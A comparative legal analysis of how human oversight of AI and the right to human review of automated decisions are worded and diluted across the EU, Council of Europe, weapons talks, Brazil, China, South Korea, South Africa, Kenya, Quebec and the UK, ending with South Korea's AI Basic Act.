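The Korean phrase in Article 34 is *saram-ui gwalli·gamdok*, "management and supervision by a person". *Gwalli* is the ordinary word for management, which suggests running the system as well as watching it. *Gamdok* is the Korean Civil Act's word for parents' supervision of their children and employers' supervision of their employees, and those who neglect this duty can be liable for the resulting damage. It is therefore close in meaning to German *Aufsicht*, probably closer than French *contrôle* is. A Korean judge who drew on the Civil Act would find a demanding idea of supervision there, but the one-line clause in Article 34 has no equivalent of "effectively" to support that reading.

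China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms use a different idea, *rengong ganyu*, usually translated as "manual intervention" or "human intervention". *Ganyu* means stepping in, which is narrower than supervising. *Rengong* means "done by human labour", or "man-made" in *rengong zhineng*, "artificial intelligence". The word describes how a task is done more than a person with rights or authority. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI, which are not binding law, go further and call for AI to remain under human control (*kongzhi*) at all times. Translating both terms as "human oversight" would hide the difference between stepping into a process and being in charge of it.

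Brazil had the easiest task because the EU had already translated its proposal into Portuguese. Bill 2338, introduced in the Brazilian Senate in 2023, uses *supervisão humana*, and its list of principles calls for it to be *efetiva*, which, like the Spanish word, tends to mean "real". Brazil's data protection law uses a separate word, *revisão*, for the review of an automated decision, so Portuguese distinguishes supervision from review, as English does.

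These terms give Legrand some support. The Chinese term in particular reflects a different idea of the person's role. But the Korean case suggests that legal traditions can carry meaning across languages. Korean private law borrowed much from German law, largely through Japan, and its word for supervision carries similar duties.

### "Effective", "meaningful" and "appropriate"

Laws and treaties usually attach a qualifier to the oversight they require. The choice of qualifier affects what a court can demand of, for example, a welfare office where one caseworker clears 200 fraud alerts an hour.

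If oversight must be *effective*, a court can ask about results, such as how many false alerts the caseworker caught. The office might have to produce test data, which is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may not show whether oversight works, and experiments with real overseers, which cost far more and have to be repeated in different settings. A court that accepted a checklist would in practice be applying the weaker French sense of "effective".

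If oversight must be *meaningful*, the court would look at what the caseworker did. Eighteen seconds per file is barely enough time to open it, so the office would probably lose even if nobody produced statistics on errors. European data protection authorities have used the word this way in guidance on automated decisions, which contrasts meaningful oversight with a "token gesture". The weakness of this standard is that a careful reviewer can meet it and still be wrong most of the time.

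*Appropriate* gives the office the most discretion. The office can answer that the alerts only trigger a letter, that staff are scarce, and that a quick glance is appropriate to the stakes. The court can reject an unreasonable answer, but it starts from the office's choice. In some settings, the appropriate amount of human involvement may be none. Article 14 uses the strongest of these words, "effectively", for the general duty and the weakest, "appropriate", for the individual abilities.

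### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a Framework Convention on AI in May 2024. The organisation's 46 member states negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The negotiators therefore came from civil law and common law countries, including some that did not intend to pass a law like the AI Act.

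Article 8 obliges each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". It does not use the word "human". The convention's explanatory report describes oversight broadly, including audits, certification, codes of practice and supervisory authorities. A state could plausibly comply by having a regulator inspect AI companies, without requiring anyone to watch a particular system or be able to stop it. The word "maintain" also allows a state to rely on existing laws. Article 8 does not clearly require any of the seven elements of oversight.

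Article 15 comes closer. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, the people affected must have effective procedural safeguards. The explanatory report mentions human review before or after the decision as an example, which is much weaker than including it as a right in the treaty.

The negotiators' disagreements are clearest in the rules on private companies. The United States and some other countries wanted the obligations to cover mainly public authorities, while the EU wanted companies included. Under the compromise in Article 3, a state must address the risks from private companies, but can choose between applying the convention's obligations to them and taking "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose the second option when it signed in May 2025, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The EU made its own declaration on private companies when it ratified. Because states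 have this choice, even the weak duty in Article 8 may not apply to a private employer's hiring software in every country that joins.

The wide wording attracted signatures. By 15 June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan and Uruguay. Ratification, by which a state agrees to be bound, has been slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Japan, Israel and Iceland as having only signed, and gives no date of entry into force for the EU. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three.

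### Control or judgment over weapons

States have argued even longer over a single phrase in the talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The AI Act does not cover military systems, so these talks are the main place where states discuss human oversight of the use of force. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

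The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. A recruiter who approves every rejection unread has the same lack of control, but with a weapon the consequences are lethal. Supporters have never agreed on exactly how much a person must know or be able to do, but the phrase focuses on the link between that person and the particular attack.

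The United States prefers the wording of its own military policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats argue that no single level suits every weapon, and that judgment does not require manual control. A commander might exercise it by choosing the area, time and type of target before launching a weapon that then searches for hours on its own. They also point out that autonomy can sometimes make an attack more accurate. These are reasonable objections to requiring manual control of every weapon, but the American wording lets the military that uses the weapon decide what is appropriate.

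In the United States, the American phrase means more than its wording suggests, because the directive also requires testing and a review by senior officials before the military develops or fields many such weapons. A treaty that adopted the phrase without the reviews would lose most of this added meaning. In its drafts, the CCW's expert group tried to combine the two positions with the formula "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which takes "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American phrase and "control" from the other camp.

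By November 2026, the dispute had shifted from what a rule should say to whether states would negotiate one. Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, described the conference of 16–20 November as a chance to deliberate on the basis for a future instrument. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the wording changed that week. A clear majority first backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". On Friday the wording became "framework protocol", a term few delegates seemed to understand.

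At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the proposal used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and omitted "prohibitions and restrictions". The final decision was to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

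Løvold clearly favours a treaty, and some of the account comes from closed meetings and corridor talk, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The verb may matter less than the fight over it suggests. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on a Russian proposal, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, which produced a binding treaty. The bigger losses in Geneva were the commitment to a protocol and the reference to prohibitions.

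### Does vague wording help a rule travel?

The Council of Europe's convention is the best evidence that vague wording helps governments agree. Governments that disagreed about almost everything else in AI regulation accepted "adequate" oversight, but the duty they accepted no longer requires a human. Vague wording has also achieved less than its defenders might hope. Most signatories were slow to ratify the convention, and in Geneva, delegates spent a week softening the wording and agreed on a mandate to keep working, with no rule on human control.

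Precise wording can also carry over from one legal system to another. Article 14's list changed only slightly across five languages, and Brazil's bill adopted a similar list. Brazil did not need consent from the United States or Russia to do so. The AI Act was a compromise among 27 governments and the European Parliament, but it could pass by a qualified majority, so no single government could remove the reference to a stop button. The need for everyone to agree seems to make rules vague more than the number of languages or legal traditions does.

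South Korea does not fit this explanation well. Its legislature did not have to satisfy a foreign government and had a detailed model available, but it still reduced the oversight duty to one line.

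## How did the right to human review spread, and what was lost on the way?

The right to human review has a longer record than Article 14 of the AI Act, which is too new to show how an oversight rule fares over time in a foreign legal system. The right comes from a French law of 1978, which the EU generalised in 1995 and rewrote in 2016. Legislatures on four other continents have since adopted versions of it. Nearly all of these versions still let people demand some response to an automated decision, but fewer guarantee that a human will provide it.

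### From a French ban to a European right

The French Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), adopted in December of that year, contains two bans. Courts could not base a decision that involved judging someone's behaviour on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. The ban on administrative and private decisions was narrower and applied only when such a profile was the sole basis (*seul fondement*). A bank manager could therefore consult a computer's profile of a customer if the decision also rested on something else, while a judge arguably could not rely on one even in part. France still treats courts separately. When parliament adapted the law to the GDPR, Forteza's *Amendement n° CL104* (2018) kept the stricter rule for them.

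The French law required a human to take part in the decision from the start, so it gave people no right to ask for a human reviewer. Article 3 instead entitled them to know and contest the data and reasoning behind any automated result used against them.

Article 15 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive turned the ban into a right by requiring member states to grant every person the right "not to be subject to a decision" of this kind. Bygrave (2000) pointed out in *Minding the machine* that this left member states a choice in how to implement it. Norway gave people a right that they had to exercise, so an automated decision was lawful until somebody objected. Belgium prohibited such decisions, with exceptions.

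The directive covered decisions that had legal or other significant effects and rested "solely" on automated processing. The processing also had to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. Bygrave read the rule as covering software that refused credit after analysing a customer's payment history, but not a cash machine that refused a withdrawal because the account was empty. Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards because so many conditions had to hold at once.

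The directive also made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, provided that the person's interests had some protection. Its only example of protection was an arrangement that let people give their point of view. Bygrave presumed that somebody responsible for the decision had to take that view into account, but the text did not require it.

The European Commission still saw a need for human involvement. In 1990 it warned that people would lose their influence over institutions that judged them only by their "data shadow". Two years later it worried that a machine's result looks so objective that a human decision-maker "may attach too much weight" to it, an early description of automation bias. It suggested that a lender whose software gave an applicant a bad score could delay its answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. That suggestion appeared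 in the Commission's commentary on a draft but not in the directive.

Human review entered the text of EU law with Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. Rijo (2026) sets out the article's rules in *Explaining automated decision-making*. It covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the software evaluates anyone's personality. An organisation may take such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not list them. A right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital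 71, which is part of the preamble and is not binding by itself.

Lawyers still dispute whether Article 22 is a ban or a right. It is worded as a right, but European data protection authorities read it as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it.

The difference mattered in the largest penalty under the article so far. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. A French human rights group complained on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and in August 2026 it fined the company €824,990,000. The French regulator's *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026) attributes the finding against Uber to the "complete absence of human intervention". The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990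 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* adds that Uber broke a second duty by telling drivers too little about the system.

Uber has appealed. It told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But if Article 22 is a ban, a later review does not undo the breach, and the regulator does not have to show that any driver asked for a review. The outcome for a driver in the same position would be quite different under the laws that other countries modelled on the European rule.

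### Brazil removes the human

Bygrave doubted in 2000 that the rule would spread far beyond Europe. The EU had just agreed terms for sending data to the United States that did not include the rule, so Bygrave thought it would probably not demand the rule of other countries, and foreign legislators had shown little interest. Bygrave was closer to right about EU pressure than about foreign interest. In December 2021 the EU accepted South Korea's data protection law as adequate, which lets companies send personal data there freely, although the law had no general rule on automated decisions. South Korea added one 15 months later anyway.

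Brazil acted earlier, with a 2018 data protection law. Article 20 let people request review by a natural person (*revisão, por pessoa natural*) of decisions based solely on automated processing that affected their interests. The law did not ban such decisions, so a company could let software decide and had to act only when someone asked for a review. In other ways the right was wider than the European one, because it had no exceptions for contracts or consent and did not require the effect to be significant.

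Brazil's data protection law lost its requirement for a human reviewer before it took effect. In December 2018 President Michel Temer issued a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law while Congress considers it, that deleted the words *por pessoa natural* ("by a natural person"). In 2019 Congress restored a weaker version of the requirement in a new paragraph. A natural person had to carry out the review, but under rules in which the data protection authority would take into account the size of the organisation and the volume of data.

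President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. He argued in his veto message that the requirement would make many companies' business models unviable, especially those of start-ups. He also argued that it would harm credit risk analysis, which would affect the supply of credit and even inflation. Congress did not override the veto.

A Brazilian driver can therefore still demand a review and ask for clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision. If the company withholds that information as a trade secret, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. But the company can argue that a second program may carry out the review. Such a program might detect a rating attached to the wrong account, but it would be much less likely to detect that a driver's ratings fell during a month of roadworks, unless somebody had programmed it to check for such events.

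Kahn-Freund's term "dilution" describes this well, since the right to review survived without the requirement that a human carry it out, which had given it most of its force. The first text explicitly required a human reviewer, and two presidents removed that wording, the second for stated economic reasons. The loss did not result from a mistranslation or a judge's unfamiliarity with a foreign idea.

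### China and South Korea let people refuse

Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a person may demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a "major impact" on their rights and interests, and may refuse the decision if it was made "solely" by automated means. The article has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so on paper it reaches further than the GDPR. It also requires fair results and forbids unreasonable differences in price.

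However, Article 24 does not specify what happens after someone refuses an automated decision. A driver who refused an automated deactivation would presumably get a new decision in which a human took part, but the article does not describe that human's role or give the driver an express right to contest the new decision.

South Korea's Article 37-2, in force since March 2024, is more specific. People may refuse a decision made by a "fully automated system", which expressly includes AI, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. The organisation must then either not apply the decision or take measures such as "reprocessing through human intervention", unless it has a good reason not to. The article excludes automatic decisions that public authorities make under a separate administrative statute.

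South Korea's other exceptions closely resemble the EU's but have nearly the opposite effect. In the EU, a contract or explicit consent allows the automated decision but also gives the person the right to human intervention. In South Korea, consent, legal authorisation or contractual necessity removes the right to refuse. The person can still ask for an explanation, or submit an opinion and ask the organisation to consider it. If a platform could show that deactivating a driver was necessary to perform their contract, the driver could not insist on human review.

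### South Africa and Kenya borrow from different dates

Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (2013) bans subjecting a person to a decision with legal or substantial effects that is based solely on automated processing intended to provide a profile. Under the contract exception, a company that has not granted the person's request must let them "make representations" and give them "sufficient information about the underlying logic" to do so. The Act also protects companies, so a small firm turned down by a bank's software can rely on section 71.

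Section 71 of South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act does not mention human intervention because the legislature worked from the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, before the EU added a right to human intervention in the GDPR. Section 71 still follows the older model, so comparing it with today's GDPR would wrongly suggest that South Africa removed the right.

The opening of section 35 of Kenya's Data Protection Act 2019 follows Article 22 of the GDPR almost word for word, but its consent exception doesn't require explicit consent. The rest of the section resembles the UK's Data Protection Act 2018. The organisation must notify the person in writing that the decision was fully automated. The person may then ask it to "reconsider the decision" or to take a new one that is "not based solely on automated processing".

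In Britain, that procedure applied only to decisions that a law had authorised. Kenya applied it to every solely automated decision with legal or significant effects, so more people could use it. The procedure's weak point is the word "or", because an organisation that only reconsiders a decision might do so with the same software. In 2026 the Kenyan regulator addressed this by requiring a way for people to contest decisions and reach a human with authority to reverse them, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

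### Quebec names the reviewer

Quebec applies civil law to private disputes, while the other Canadian provinces use common law. When Quebec reformed its private-sector privacy law in 2021, the federal equivalent had no rule on automated decisions. Canada's lapsed AI bill would have given people an explanation but no human review.

Section 12.1 of the Quebec law, in force since September 2023, requires an enterprise to tell people when it has based a decision "exclusively" on automated processing. On request, the enterprise must give them the reasons and the main factors, and let them correct the data. It must also let them submit observations to a staff member who is "in a position to review the decision". The section does not ban automated decisions or let anyone refuse them.

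That last phrase deals with the reviewer's authority, which Article 22 of the GDPR leaves to interpretation. A call-centre worker who can only read out the software's result would not satisfy it. Quebec also sets no threshold of significance, so the duty covers small decisions as well as dismissals. The staff member must be able to review the decision, but the section does not expressly require a new decision or even a reply.

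Language may explain this better than Quebec's civil law tradition does. The French text of section 12.1 covers a decision *fondée exclusivement sur un traitement automatisé*, the same words as the French version of the GDPR, so drafters could borrow the phrase without translating it. Brazil also has a civil law tradition, but it removed the human reviewer from its law.

### Britain rewrites the rule it inherited

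The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new Articles 22A to 22D took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, calls the change a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation can now let software take significant decisions without needing a contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent.

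Two restrictions remain. Automated decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal basis. Organisations also cannot take automated decisions on the basis of "recognised legitimate interests", a set of public-interest purposes that the law approves in advance.

The new text, which the UK government publishes as *Rights of the data subject*, defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. European regulators had long read the word "solely" this way, and Britain has now put the test into the statute. With Parliament's approval, ministers may also specify cases in which human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. If they counted a quick check as meaningful, every decision with such a check would fall outside the safeguards.

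Those safeguards are information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the outcome. They apply to every significant decision taken without meaningful human involvement, including those authorised by a law, where the GDPR would let that law set the details. Britain therefore gave up the general ban but kept the right to human review, and in this respect extended it. A British driver can still get a human to review a deactivation, but the platform doesn't have to involve one until the driver asks, and by then the driver may have lost a week's income.

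The rules for the police, published as *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), differ slightly in that a legal effect counts only if it is "adverse". The Commission's 1992 draft of the original directive had a similar limit, which the final version dropped.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for meaningful involvement. The person should:

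- review the decision at a point when this can still change the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

A person must be meaningfully involved in each decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or entering the data does not count either. One of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement is a human resources manager who reviews the data after a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and then decides to issue a warning. A bank does not meet the standard if its staff look at a credit limit only when the customer challenges it.

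Several of these criteria match what the AI Act requires of a competent overseer, although they come from a different law and serve a different purpose. An organisation that meets them avoids the duties on automated decisions altogether. The guidance is not final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) says the regulator plans to use the guidance in a statutory code of practice. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

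The EU may partly follow Britain. In November 2025 the Commission proposed restating Article 22 as conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. The proposal would let an organisation rely on software alone even where a human could have made the decision. PPC Land notes that the case against Uber would have looked different under that text.

### What the versions leave out

| Law | Ban or right | Decisions covered | What the person may demand | Does the text guarantee a human reviewer? |
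|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Ban, stricter for courts | Judgments of behaviour based on an automated profile | The data and reasoning, and a chance to contest them | No, but a human must take part from the start |
| EU directive, 1995 | Right, which states could turn into a ban | Solely automated evaluations with legal or significant effects | Not to be subject to the decision; in some exceptions, to give a view | No |
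| GDPR, Article 22 | Worded as a right, enforced as a ban | Solely automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest | Yes, in contract and consent cases |
| Brazil, Article 20 | Right | Solely automated, affecting the person's interests | Review and information on the criteria | No, after the veto |
| China, Article 24 | Right | Solely automated, with a major impact | An explanation, or to refuse the decision | No |
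| South Korea, Article 37-2 | Right | Fully automated, with a significant effect on rights or duties | An explanation and, outside the exceptions, to refuse | No, human reprocessing is one option |
| South Africa, section 71 | Ban | Solely automated profiles with legal or substantial effects | In some exceptions, information on the logic and a chance to respond | No |
| Kenya, section 35 | Right | Solely automated, with legal or significant effects | Written notice, then reconsideration or a new decision | Only if there is a new decision |
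| Quebec, section 12.1 | Right, with a duty to notify | Any exclusively automated decision | Reasons, correction and a chance to comment | A person able to review must receive the comments |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Right, with a ban for some sensitive data | Significant, without meaningful human involvement | Information, a hearing, human intervention and a way to contest | Yes |

The six countries and provinces outside Europe most often omit the guarantee that a human will reconsider the decision. Only Quebec provides for a suitable person in every case, and even that person does not have to decide again. South Korea and Kenya treat human involvement as one of several possible responses. The default ban on solely automated decisions is nearly as rare, and only South Africa has one.

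The right to information about a decision has survived the move between legal systems much better than the right to human review. Brazil, China, South Korea, South Africa and Quebec all include some right to an explanation, or to the logic or criteria behind the decision, in their main provision on automated decisions. The GDPR has it only in the preamble and in separate articles on transparency. Cost probably explains much of this. A company can write one description of its scoring criteria and send it to everyone who asks, but a reviewer has to spend time on each case, a point made in the Brazilian veto.

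Since 1995, every version of the right has applied only to decisions that software makes alone or without meaningful human involvement. If a dispatcher at the platform glances at each deactivation and approves it, the company will argue that none of these rights applies, and the driver may have less protection than if the software had decided alone.

### How often do people use it?

British figures suggest few decisions reach the threshold, at least as organisations describe them. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 1% of businesses handling digital personal data reported automated decision-making, as did 10% of large ones. In finance, 55% of AI applications involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. The ICO found that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and it infers that a human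 usually remains involved.

The label is weak evidence of that, because a company has a good reason to choose it. The ICO's own work on recruitment suggests otherwise. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the regulator's conclusion that employers need a greater range of safeguards than its evidence suggested they had.

People also have to know that the right exists, and nearly two in five Dutch residents did not, according to a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026. Where people must request a review, as in Brazil and now in Britain, this lack of awareness reduces use of the right. A ban depends less on public awareness, because a regulator can act on behalf of people who have never heard of the rule.

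Regulators seldom impose fines. According to European statistics cited by PPC Land, the Netherlands imposed them in 0.03% of data protection cases between 2018 and 2023. Other authorities have begun to apply Article 22, including Austria's, which found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025. But large fines often face legal challenges. By May 2026, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or were still being challenged.

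None of these figures shows how many people asked for a human review or how often the reviewer changed the decision, and the Uber case cannot supply those numbers either. The drivers' complaint reached the French regulator in 2020, and the fine came six years later, after Uber had stopped the practice.

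## What did South Korea and Brazil keep from the European rule?

South Korea enacted one line on human oversight and left the details to officials. Brazil's bill began with a list copied almost entirely from a European draft, but Congress has not yet passed the bill.

### One line in the Korean Act

Item 4 of Article 34(1) reads *고영향 인공지능에 대한 사람의 관리·감독*. The phrase has no verb, so translators have to supply one. Park translates it as "To assign human management and oversight of high-impact AI", while the Future of Privacy Forum uses "ensuring". The choice matters a little because a company can assign oversight to someone without ensuring that they do it well.

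The sentence that introduces the list requires a business that provides high-impact AI, or a product or service using it, to carry out the listed measures "in accordance with Presidential Decree". Two further paragraphs soften this requirement. The minister sets out the details of each measure in a public notice but can only recommend that businesses follow them. A business that has taken equivalent measures, as defined by decree, counts as having complied.

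Article 34 therefore does not include a list of abilities, the word "effectively" or a "stop" button. To find out what the line requires, a company has to read three more layers of rules. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* sets out this hierarchy.

| Layer | What it adds on human oversight | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Act, Article 34 | The duty, in one line | Binding |
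| Enforcement decree | Disclosure of oversight measures, and exemptions for some sectors | Binding |
| Ministry's notice | Separate measures for development and for operation | The minister may recommend compliance |
| Guidelines on operators' duties | Standards and methods for human involvement, inspections, training | Not binding |

### What the lower layers add

The draft decree required operators of high-impact AI to publish their main measures, including those on supervision, though they could withhold trade secrets, Asia Business Daily reported. In a column, the lawyer Lee Keun-woo lists the duties that companies should expect under Article 34 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. One is to post contact details for whoever manages and supervises the system, which would be hard to do without appointing someone.

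The decree also exempts digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships from some or all of the operators' duties if they comply with the laws of their own sector. According to Park, the ministry has acknowledged that few systems other than highly automated self-driving cars currently count as high-impact. Because the decree wholly or partly exempts those cars, the oversight requirement may bind very few products today. The ministry describes the rules as aimed at future risks.

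The notice divides oversight into a development stage and an operation stage, and the guidelines give details for each. Four of the 23 items in the guidelines on operators' duties concern human control. At the development stage, a business sets standards for when people get involved and chooses the methods they use, which include error detection and a kill switch. At the operation stage, it inspects the system regularly and provides education and training. South Korea's non-binding guidelines therefore include a control that the European Union put in its statute.

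The ministry drew these items from the EU AI Act, the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, and an earlier guideline by South Korea's telecommunications standards body, which also drafted the new one. Businesses had no time to study the final version because the government issued the decree on 21 January 2026 and the guidelines on 22 January, the day South Korea's Act took effect.

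None of the four items is about automation bias. The government does mention the problem in 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of national ethics principles that lists excessive dependence on AI and weakened human autonomy as concerns for individuals. But the principles express shared values and don't oblige a company to warn the person who checks its credit scores.

### Who oversees, and for whom?

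The Act places its duties on two kinds of "AI business operators", those that develop AI and provide it to others and those that use a developer's AI to provide a product or service. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026) gives Naver and OpenAI as examples of the first kind and Wrtn, a Korean company whose writing service runs on other firms' models, as an example of the second. Someone who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is a user, not an operator.

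All four items on human control apply to both kinds of operator but not to users, which in the ministry's view include the hospitals and employers that deploy the system. A reseller, often a start-up, therefore has to arrange inspections and training for a customer much larger than itself, whereas the EU mainly asks distributors to check a product's markings and paperwork. A developer that releases its model for anyone to download cannot know whom to train.

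When a system affects someone other than its user, the guidelines advise operators to design their user protection with "affected persons" in mind and to consider those people's opinions once or twice every half-year. Park points out that the statute gives no basis for this, since it protects only users, except in its clause on impact assessments.

The word "provide" has opened another gap. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports that the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned about it at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November. A bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications could argue that it provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it is neither kind of operator and has no duties under Article 34. By the same reasoning, it would not have to tell applicants that software had assessed them, and people who don't know that can hardly contest the result. Kang did not say the argument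 was correct, but asked for the law to rule it out.

The ministry's guidelines give the bank some support, because they exclude businesses that use AI internally to develop their own products or services. But *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports that in October the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents big business, proposed 19 changes to the Act and objected that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as AI offered to customers. Ten months after the Act took effect, lawyers and companies disagreed about whether it covers internal use, one of the most common ways of using AI.

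Teubner's idea of a legal irritant explains more here than translation does. The ministry deliberately spared deployers, but there is no sign that anyone planned for a bank to escape the duties by building its own software, when a supplier selling it the same software would have had to meet them.

### When does a human signature count?

In Park's reading, the ministry's guidelines keep most systems with a person in the decision out of the high-impact category. Lee reads them more strictly. To count as high-impact, a system must fall within a listed area and have serious enough effects, and one factor in the second test is how far people really intervene. Lee argues that if a recruiter simply copies the software's ranking, a human name on the approval form will not easily take the system out of the category. A process with only an "approve" button may even count against the company, as a record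 that human involvement was a formality.

Lee's reading would again cover the employer's software when a recruiter approves every rejection unread, but the employer would still have no duty. Kang also sees a practical difficulty. When staff consult an AI score before deciding, someone has to establish how much the score influenced the result, and the criteria for that remain unclear.

Companies are evidently unsure which systems count as high-impact. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online queries about the Act by September 2026, 117 of them about whether a system was high-impact. Only questions about transparency, at 212, were more common. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants the criteria in a statute or binding regulation so that businesses can predict the outcome. The government has chosen to revise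 the guidelines instead, according to 서울신문's *[단독] 생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026).

### Orders first, fines later

If a business ignores Article 34, the ministry can investigate and order it to correct or stop the violation. The business faces a fine only if it disobeys the order. Even the maximum fine is trivial for a large bank, so the ministry's power to order a suspension is the more serious threat.

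Lee reminds companies that they still have to meet their duties during the ministry's grace period, which defers only the sanctions. This could matter in a private lawsuit, where an injured person might cite a missing safeguard as evidence of negligence even if the ministry had not acted. It matters less to an official deciding what to enforce this year.

### Did the ministry repair the statute?

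Park finds that the ministry's rules reduced the Act's burden across industry and worked around some drafting errors, mostly in the sections on labelling AI-generated content. The Act also failed to distinguish between developers, sellers and deployers, and the rules did more harm than good on this point. The ministry could not rewrite the definitions without going back to parliament, so it reinterpreted them. This imposed duties meant for deployers on companies that cannot perform them.

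South Korea's presidential council on AI reached a similar conclusion. In the final version of its action plan, published in February 2026, the council criticises the Act and its draft rules for lacking clarity, fairness, enforceability and consistency with other countries' laws. It instructs the ministry to prepare amendments that would protect "affected persons" in place of "users" and divide the duties properly along the supply chain. Park helped to shape that part of the plan, so it does not independently confirm Park's view.

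The amendments could strengthen oversight or remove much of it. Park would delete duties that belong to the deployment stage, including real-time human oversight, and leave them to laws for each sector. Developers of safety-critical systems would still have to build functions that make oversight possible. This proposal is in tension with Park's own view that deployers should keep a human in the loop for decisions about people's rights. If parliament adopted it before the sectoral laws were in place, a power plant's software would have a stop control, but no one would be required to oversee software that screens job applicants.

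Members of parliament are also writing amendments. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work to employees or manages them. Another would make businesses define in advance what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf) is allowed to do. None of the bills described there would rewrite the line on human oversight. The software industry body BSA (2026) asked the ministry to postpone a further notice, on the largest models, until it had finished reworking the Act.

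The current distinction leaves much unsettled for AI agents. 김 also reports the views of Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly's research service, who argues that checking an agent's work only at the end may be too late to prevent damage, while requiring a person to approve every step leaves little point in using the agent. Jeong therefore wants rules that separate the actions a human must confirm beforehand from those the agent may take alone, but only after an assessment of what the rules would cost.

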